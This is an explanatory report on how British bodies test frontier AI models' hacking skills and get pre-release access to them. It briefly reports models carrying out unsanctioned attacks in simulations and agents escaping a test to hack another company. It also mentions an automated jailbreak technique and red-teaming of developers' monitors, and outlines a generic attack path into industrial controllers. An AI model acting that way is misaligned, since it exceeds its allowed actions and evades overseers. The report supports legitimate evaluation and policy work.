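# How the UK tests AI cyber risk to national infrastructure: the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and LASR

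## The three bodies and the terms needed to follow their work

Three British organisations share the work of studying how artificial intelligence (AI) could harm the country's essential services. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside central government that tests the most capable AI models, partly to learn how well they can break into computer systems. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It assesses cyber threats to the country and advises organisations on how to defend themselves. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) funds and connects research on AI and national security. It is a partnership of government bodies, universities and a private company.

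The arrangement is young and has changed often. The NCSC, the oldest of the three, dates from 2016. AISI grew out of a 2023 taskforce and has had four names. LASR dates from November 2024. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed AISI, so official pages and press reports from that year differ on who is responsible for what.

### What an attacker would be attacking

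A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes quickly. In spring 2026, AISI was publishing results on Claude Mythos Preview, from the American developer Anthropic, and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI. The index of posts in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that the institute had moved on to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by late September.

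Critical national infrastructure (CNI) means the systems whose loss would seriously harm the country. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives hospitals, electricity, water and finance as examples. Much of this infrastructure runs on the same kinds of computers that offices use, so an attacker could hit it by scrambling a hospital's patient records or stopping a bank's payments, without touching any industrial machinery.

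Operational technology (OT) is the general name for computers and devices that run physical processes, as opposed to office IT. ITPro's *A ‘perfect storm’* mentions energy systems and production lines as its usual settings. Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques* reports that Richard Horne, the chief executive of the NCSC, gave a longer list in a November 2026 speech: electricity distribution, floodgates at water works, dams, production lines, and heating and cooling. He also pointed to recent attacks on the refrigeration of French supermarkets. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT made up of the controllers, sensors and operator screens that run a plant or a network.

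Most plants have an office attached, and the office is often the way in. Take an invented water company:

1. The attacker emails someone in the accounts department, who types her password into a fake login page.
2. With that password the attacker gets into the office network, looks around, and finds an administrator's credentials that open many more machines.
3. The attacker then searches for a machine that can talk to both the office and the plant. There often is one, because managers want production figures on their desks and engineers want to reach the plant from home.
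4. Through that machine the attacker reaches an engineer's workstation inside the plant, which holds the software for programming the controllers.
5. A controller is a small, rugged computer that reads a sensor (the chlorine level, say) and opens or closes a valve in response. The attacker changes the level at which it acts, and the treatment of the water changes with it.

If the attacker can also alter what the operators see on their screens, the staff may not notice for some time.

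Steps 1 to 3 would look much the same at a law firm, but steps 4 and 5 require knowledge of the particular plant and of equipment that few hackers ever encounter. A mistake in those later steps may trip an alarm or have no effect. A model that does well against office networks has therefore shown that it can manage the first three steps, but its skill with the controllers still has to be tested separately.

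Real attackers target such plants. In December 2025, groups linked to Russian military and intelligence services attacked two combined heat and power plants and a renewable energy management system in Poland, according to Computer Weekly's *Nation states responsible for ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks against UK*. Folha de Pernambuco reports that Britain and EU member states blamed the FSB, Russia's security service, and that half a million people could have lost electricity in winter if the attack had succeeded.

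Testing cyberattacks on a working power station would be irresponsible, so testers build a cyber range, a simulated network where a person or an AI model can attempt a multi-step attack without harming anyone. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A range can also include simulated industrial equipment.

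### The AI Security Institute

AISI began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which was then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, at then prime minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to Eastern Eye, some critics thought the institute would slow innovation or repeat work that companies were already doing. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, and by May it had more than 30 researchers. The AI Security Institute now says it has over 100 technical staff.

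The AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The new name came with a focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. Cyber attacks are only one part of the institute's work. Its list of research areas also includes whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, whether people can keep control of them if they do not, and how they might sway people's opinions.

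AISI has no power over the companies. It does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye notes, and it cannot demand to see them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. In October 2026 the government promised stronger protections, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that it would legislate "wherever necessary". But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

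Henry de Zoete has been the institute's director since August 2026. He advised Sunak on AI in 2023 and 2024 and led the work to set up AISI, according to the government's biography of *Henry De Zoete*. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes both men as joining the organisation, but Burnikell had already been head of safety in the original taskforce and later deputy director of AISI's research unit, according to the government's biography of *Nate Burnikell*. The chair is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Jade Leung, who had been both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, left these full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security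 Institute* (2026).

The institute has a budget of about £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing. Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world and puts its American counterpart's budget at $10 million a year. The piece also says the British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025. That is probably several years of the annual budget added together rather than extra money, since it equals a little over three and a half years of funding at the present rate.

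On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The article doesn't give the period the money covers. The £120 million would add £40 million a year, or about 60 per cent of AISI's present budget, if spread over three years, and would nearly triple that budget if spent in one. The money is part of a package of around £600 million, most of it for defence against health and security threats from AI, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

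### Which department is in charge

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until the summer of 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the official fact sheet of 22 July, sets out AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and the transfer of DSIT's functions to other departments. Many outdated pages still place AISI in DSIT. At the end of November, so did the footer on AISI's own web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

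Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* explains that Narayan, the minister for AI, attends cabinet and divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI has therefore moved closer to the prime minister, but its chair, Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. That is a real worry for a body whose main asset is a hundred or so technical specialists. Downing Street replied that spreading DSIT's work across government would make technology an engine of economic growth, which does not really address Hogarth's concern about staff.

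It is less clear which department is responsible for cyber security policy. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reports that the digital brief has returned to the culture department, now the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The Cabinet Office's fact sheet assigns telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service to DCMS but does not mention cyber policy. The best evidence is Cyber Shield, a five-year project to build automated cyber defences on a national scale, which was running by the autumn. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology industry's trade association, describes it as a joint effort of the NCSC and DCMS. At least part of the cyber brief therefore seems to have gone to DCMS, and a report that names DSIT as its owner most likely describes the position before July. The Home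 Office also has a share, because the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sits there. He wrote a foreword to the NCSC's 2026 review, and in April he announced £90 million over three years to strengthen cyber security.

### The National Cyber Security Centre

The NCSC remained part of GCHQ after these changes. Horne runs the NCSC, and Anne Keast-Butler is the director of GCHQ, as Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026) notes. Unlike AISI, the NCSC sits within an agency that gathers intelligence on foreign states. That matters because hostile states are now responsible, directly or indirectly, for the majority of the most serious cyber incidents in Britain, as Horne told the conference covered in The Straits Times' *UK must brace itself for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says*.

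The NCSC is the country's technical authority for cyber security, so government and industry look to it for the official view on good security. According to techUK, its incident team received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year covered by its 2026 review. Its Early Warning service alerts organisations to possible security problems on their networks. Cyber Essentials is a certificate for basic precautions, and the Cyber Assessment Framework is a more demanding assessment for organisations that run essential services.

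This work relies mainly on advice and persuasion. Legislation sets the legal duties of operators of essential services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October 2026, would extend those duties, bring new sectors under regulation and give the government new powers to act.

The NCSC also received money in the October Budget. The largest stated amount is £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre to understand and reduce the weaknesses that attackers could find in the country's systems, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The NCSC will also expand in Manchester, with funding that CNA reports without specifying the amount.

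### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster (a senior minister in the Cabinet Office), announced LASR at a NATO conference on cyber defence in London on 25 November 2024. He spoke of an AI arms race and said the laboratory would bring together experts from industry, universities and government to assess what AI means for national security. It started with £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which supports the government's national security work, and the government invited private companies to help fund the laboratory.

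LASR looked more like a consortium than a laboratory with its own building and director. Its launch notice (LASR, 2024) lists as partners the government, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a consultancy that also provides workspace for technology firms. The notice names no head, which makes it harder to say whom LASR answers to than it is for the NCSC, which has a chief executive and a parent agency, or for AISI, which has a director and a minister.

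### Who does what, and where the work overlaps

On paper the division of labour is fairly clean.

| Task | Main body | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | AISI | AISI's American counterpart, in some joint tests |
| Assessing threats to the country | NCSC | AISI, which briefs policymakers on what new models can do |
| Advising operators of infrastructure | NCSC | AISI, in joint publications on cyber defence |
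| Research on AI and national security | LASR | AISI, through its own research and its grants |

The last column is untidy, especially for research, because the three bodies overlap. When the government announced LASR, its list of participants included AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute), GCHQ, the NCSC and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The trade site Telecoms.com, in *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024), remarked that AISI "seems to cover a lot of the same ground as LASR". LASR is partly a place where the other two bodies meet, so treating the three as separate institutions means counting some of the same people twice.

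Like LASR, AISI also funds outsiders. DSIT (2025) announced in March that AISI would give grants to researchers and non-profit organisations around the world. AISI puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, nearly twice LASR's initial funding. The two also draw on some of the same institutions. The Alan Turing Institute, a founding partner of LASR, worked with AISI and Anthropic on a study of how attackers could tamper with a model's training data.

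AISI and the NCSC have also published together. In September 2025 they examined whether the security industry's methods for reporting software flaws could work for flaws in AI models' safeguards. In 2026 they wrote about how defenders could use frontier models. Some of this overlap is desirable, because a useful warning to a water company needs both AISI's knowledge of what a model did in a test and the NCSC's knowledge of what attackers are doing and how the nation's networks are set up.

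The clearest personal link is Adam Beaumont, who was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, until he replaced AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, as interim director in 2025. The government's biography, *Adam Beaumont*, credits him with running an AI research laboratory and leading crisis response during major terrorist incidents. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, which broke the news, said the appointment would probably strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont ran AISI for about a year before returning to GCHQ in August 2026, so GCHQ now has a senior official with experience of running the institute that tests the models.

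The October 2026 Budget added two related bodies. A new National Agentic Security Unit will receive £40 million to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, go out of control. Manchester will get an AI Cyber Security Centre of Excellence. The unit's subject is closely related to AISI's existing research on controlling such agents, and its duty to respond to incidents is just as closely related to the NCSC's work.

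## How AISI gets access to developers' models

AISI can test a model before the developer offers it to customers only if the developer agrees to give it access, usually called pre-release access. At the end of November 2026, no British law required developers to grant it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) said that AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with the leading developers, and that it had tested more than 30 since November 2023.

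After a model is released, AISI can use it as any customer would, with its protections switched on. Early access lets AISI see what the model can do without those protections. It also gives defenders some warning, because attackers can get the model on the day it is released.

### From the agreement to the published result

AISI and the developer first agree on terms. AISI does not appear to have published the detailed testing terms it has agreed with any company, so the best evidence about how access works comes from individual tests.

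The developer then supplies a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its development. Later checkpoints can be more capable, so customers may get a stronger model than the one AISI tested. AISI first tested a preliminary version of Claude Mythos Preview and later the final one. According to the AI commentator Zvi in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the final version was a substantial step up. If AISI had stopped after the first round, its published results would have understated the model's capabilities.

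Even when developers hand over a model promptly, AISI gets it late. *Expert Insights*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues that companies use their best models internally for months before any outsider learns of them. It was criticising gaps in American export controls, but AISI has the same problem, because a test shortly before release cannot cover the months when staff were already using the model.

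Testers and developers also have to agree on whether to leave on a model's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop users from getting harmful help. If a model refuses to write an attack, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have written one that worked, so testers who want to measure skill often ask developers to turn the safeguards off. In a joint assessment with AISI in July 2026, its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), reported results for American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, although the public versions have them on. An ordinary customer account doesn't offer that option, so AISI still needs the developer's help after a model has gone on sale.

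To test the safeguards themselves, AISI needs them switched on. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for producing jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) that worked against the best-defended systems. Developers have given the testers more access than customers get for this sort of work. Whittaker, a lawyer, mentions "deep system access" from developers in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a summary of the British and American collaborations.

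How long AISI gets to test a model is less clear. Farrell (2026) notes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement. That is fast for a government body, but AISI may have had the model before the announcement, so the testing may have taken longer than six days. Testing time matters because a hurried test can miss capabilities. AISI has found that models score higher when allowed to use more computation, and longer attempts take more time to run and check.

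AISI then tells the developer what it found, so that the company can fix weaknesses before or after release. In July 2026 AISI described how its red team, specialists who attack a system to find its flaws, had been testing the monitors that frontier companies run internally, as well as the models they sell. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the developer decides what to do with AISI's advice, even when it concerns a serious risk.

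Publication comes last. Without the detailed terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may delay or edit what AISI publishes about its model.

### What is public about each developer

AISI has announced or described arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Microsoft. The table draws mainly on the dated list of posts on AISI's website. The 2026 examples come from ministers and officials.

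| Developer | Public description of the arrangement | Examples of early access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Ongoing voluntary collaborations" on model security (September 2025) | o1 in December 2024, tested jointly with the American institute; GPT-6 Astra in 2026 |
| Anthropic | The same post covers both companies | An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, also tested jointly; Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025; Mythos and Fable in 2026 |
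| Google DeepMind | A memorandum of understanding on research (December 2025), expanding an existing partnership | Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, while Google was limiting it to vetted users |
| Microsoft | A collaboration on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and on society's resilience to AI (May 2026) | No named model |

The examples of early access are probably more informative than the labels. There are more examples for OpenAI and Anthropic, even though their "collaboration" sounds less firm than a "memorandum". The Microsoft entry is the newest and least detailed, and it covers research as well as testing.

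The US has a similar arrangement. The Next Web reported that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the US Commerce Department access to models before release, through an office that also has no statutory authority. Both governments were therefore relying on the goodwill of much the same companies, though all of them are American.

Developers had not always given AISI access voluntarily. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release tests. The MPs wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused and publish their reasons, because companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, from the same period, cites reports that three of the four major developers had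 failed to provide the access AISI had requested to their latest models.

### What the NCSC and LASR can use

No public agreement appears to give either the NCSC or LASR its own access to unreleased models. Any access they have most likely comes through AISI. Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told the Lords that AISI "works closely" with the NCSC and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). That could mean anything from sharing a finished report to working on tests together. AISI also participates in LASR and can share its findings there, but there is no public evidence that LASR's university researchers have used a model before its release.

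The lack of a public agreement is weaker evidence that the NCSC has no access than that LASR has none, because the NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency, which could have private arrangements with American companies or its American counterparts. Still, AISI is the only one of the three publicly known to have access to unreleased models, so an interruption in that access could also leave the NCSC with less early evidence for its warnings.

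### The American order of June 2026

The first serious interruption to access in 2026 came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The US government did not disclose its security concern at first, and later described it as a narrow jailbreak finding.

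The ban also covered foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains. On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, removed the need for an export licence for the organisations named in its annex and for their foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

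AISI had done its early tests by then. A minister told the Lords on 16 June that AISI had been among the few bodies to get the two models before Anthropic released them, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI was running tests with Mythos 5 again by late July. But the order had shown how quickly a foreign government could remove a model that British testers and defenders were using. The Commons science committee drew that conclusion in July, warning that even allies could cut the UK off from critical technologies, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

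The US government was using requests as well as orders. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Tech Policy Press reports that Trump also signed an executive order telling officials to design a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models.

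### The dispute of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access. The model had relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations using Mythos, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that comparable American organisations had received the model and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Anthropic did not explain the decision at the time. It did give the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the decision worried people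 inside AISI as well as in Whitehall.

The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, though the 2024 complaints make that doubtful. ITPro makes the narrower claim that it was a first for an Anthropic model. But ITPro also says that AISI received Mythos 5 in April, and the April model was Mythos Preview.

AISI gave its own account in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee and had been trying to arrange a meeting with the institute since July. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, his letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. His letter did not mention Mythos. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, De Zoete acknowledged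 in a letter to Byrne that month that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had it.

De Zoete also said that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models. He gave the example of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, which AISI had tested before release. Mint quotes him as saying that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". The Astra test supports his claim that AISI sees a good sample of frontier models, but he did not claim that it sees every important one. AISI later found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, which shows that testing the sample was useful, but these findings are no substitute for tests of Mythos 5.1.

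The dispute widened after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says neither company had responded to a request for confirmation. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the following day.

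The US said it wanted to review the models first and make sure its own systems were secure before partners received them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown software flaws gives an advantage to whoever runs it first, and a government may want to patch its own networks before others start looking.

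The claim about "every new frontier model" is harder to assess, because only weeks earlier AISI had tested Astra before its release. They could both be true if American testers had finished with Astra first. The policy would then have set the order of testing, and AISI would lose its early access only when a developer released a model soon after the American review. It is also unclear whether the request was already in place when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. Politico thought the company appeared to have complied. That is consistent with the launch announcement, in which Anthropic described the model as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad.

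British officials played down the effect. The government called the UK a "world leader in AI security" and said AISI was still working closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. The government added that no country could tackle these risks alone. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations in New York promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety. Trump, whom he met there, dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

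Some later coverage described the request as a ban. Infosecurity Magazine wrote in October that the Trump administration had "blocked" access to such models by testing bodies outside the US. That description fits the June directive, which was a legal order, but the September reports describe a request that OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle have refused. They may not have felt free to refuse, since the government had shut down two of Anthropic's products three months earlier.

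#### The October settlement

On 12 October, Narayan announced in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* quotes him as saying the government had worked with the White House "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The word "retain" is consistent with the official British position, since ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. Infosecurity Magazine, however, said that testing had resumed.

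The announcement is good evidence that AISI was again testing new American models, but weaker evidence that the specific gap in September had closed. The reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the model offered as proof, Argon, belongs to Google, which had announced it only on 30 September. Google was then releasing Argon to a vetted group of cyber security experts and voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), has sections on independent external testing, so outside testers were already part of the company's plans. Narayan did not list all the models that AISI was evaluating, and The Indian Express's account of the announcement does not say that AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

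Narayan was cautious about how long the settlement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Models that nobody can withhold

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model without the developer's permission. Once such a model is released, AISI can test it without an agreement, and neither the developer nor the White House can withdraw access from AISI or from attackers.

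Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model on a hosted service and published their first joint results on 23 July. They say this arrangement limited them to a selective set of tests. One plausible reason is that testers are reluctant to send private test material through computers they do not control. An open-weight model can therefore be harder to test than a cooperative company's closed model in the days before its weights are published, when a warning would be most useful.

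One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks the month before. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

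The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The two best models had completed it six and seven times out of ten. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show whether Kimi K3 could attack well-defended networks. The test also did not cover industrial equipment.

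The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but Kimi K3 still had its own. These did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of its lower score.

The weaker model may also be the more urgent concern for defenders, because nobody can recall its weights once people have downloaded them. By contrast, a company can repair the safeguards on a closed model or, as in June, switch the model off within hours. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber skills, so early tests of a closed model also give a rough forecast of what anyone will soon be able to run. If AISI lost access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's newest models, that forecast would be less accurate.

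### Voluntary access or a legal duty

The case for a legal duty is that companies can withdraw access they give voluntarily. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions on release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has called the voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile", as Burges Salmon reports, and says the government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis. Farrell admires AISI's speed and expertise but thinks the British response to Mythos Preview lacked enforcement power, which he sees as the EU's advantage.

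Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before the June directive, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the testing to cover cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates research and so speeds up the other risks.

Defenders of the voluntary system worry that compulsion could harm AISI. The Tony Blair Institute supports a narrow law on frontier AI but argues that making AISI a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. This concern is serious because AISI benefits from help that would be hard to specify in a statute, such as engineers explaining how a safeguard works or switching it off for a test. A company facing a regulator might respond through its lawyers and provide only what the law requires. Giving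 a separate regulator the power to compel companies, while AISI kept running the tests, would avoid part of the problem, but companies might still be more guarded with AISI if its findings could lead to penalties.

The government has traditionally held that regulators should deal with AI where people use it. In an answer given in April, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) applied this to the "vast majority" of AI systems and described AISI's role as building evidence. The approach suits a medical product or a recruitment tool, which already has a regulator, better than a general-purpose model that can hack, because criminals will not use such a model under a regulator's supervision.

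The Mythos 5.1 case complicates the argument for a duty to submit models for testing. If Britain had already required testing before a UK release, the duty would probably not have applied, because Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations. A broader law could have demanded the model, but Anthropic would then have faced a British demand and an American request to wait, and the American government had far more power over it. A duty would be more useful against a company that wanted to sell in Britain but preferred not to cooperate. It would do little about a Chinese developer that puts its weights online for anyone to download.

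British governments have been close to legislating before. In February 2025, Peter Kyle said that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory and that he was confident Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. In October 2025, Lloyd answered a question about binding powers for AISI by stressing its scientific research and the role of existing regulators (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In August 2026, Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law. On 4 September, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

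The changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Narayan announced in October cover reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents and reducing AI risks in essential services, but not access to models. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement of 30 November, proposes an international principle that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. For now, according to 10 Downing Street, Burnham is relying on a request that the companies be open and act responsibly, and on an offer of independent testing by AISI.

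## How AISI measures cyber skill on single tasks

AISI's basic test of hacking ability is its narrow cyber suite, a set of nearly a hundred self-contained security problems that each require one or a few skills. The problems are capture-the-flag tasks, a format used in hacking competitions. AISI hides a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, inside a simulated system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to read the flag. Scoring needs little judgement because it only involves checking whether the model produced the right string.

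An easy task might give the model the address of a small website with a login page. The model tries some odd inputs and learns from an error message that the site puts visitors' text straight into a database command. It then enters text that makes the database return all its contents, including the flag. Other tasks involve breaking badly designed encryption or working out what a program does without its source code (reverse engineering). AISI built the advanced tasks with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Some of these tasks require exploiting flaws in how a program handles its memory, and others require unpacking disguised malicious software.

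A language model only produces text, so the testers connect it to the simulated system through a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands and returns the output. The quality of the scaffold affects the score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, reports an experiment in which two weeks of work on a scaffold raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI uses a simple scaffold to measure trends, so a well-organised attacker might do better with the same model.

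### Difficulty levels and attempts

AISI sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to solve them. The full suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, but AISI uses a subset of 70 when it wants to compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown of that subset:

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
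|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst has | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cyber security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The bands are approximate. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* described apprentice tasks as needing less than a year's experience.

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so AISI runs each task several times and averages the results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests from April 2026 in which recent models had five attempts at each task. They could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones.

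The easier levels no longer distinguish between the best models. In late 2023, models solved apprentice tasks less than 9 per cent of the time, and by late 2025 the best averaged 50 per cent. According to The Decoder, every current frontier model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026. GPT-5.5 solved practitioner tasks 99 per cent of the time. That leaves only the expert tasks to distinguish between the best models, and no model could complete any of those before April 2025.

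### Expert-level scores in 2026

Three sets of expert-level results came out in spring 2026. One is in AISI's April post on Mythos Preview, and another is in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, which summarises AISI's pre-release tests. The Decoder reported the third set from AISI's own post on GPT-5.5.

| Model | AISI's April post | OpenAI's safety report | AISI's GPT-5.5 post, as reported by The Decoder |
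|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 73% | not given | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 66.7% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not given | not given | 48.6% |

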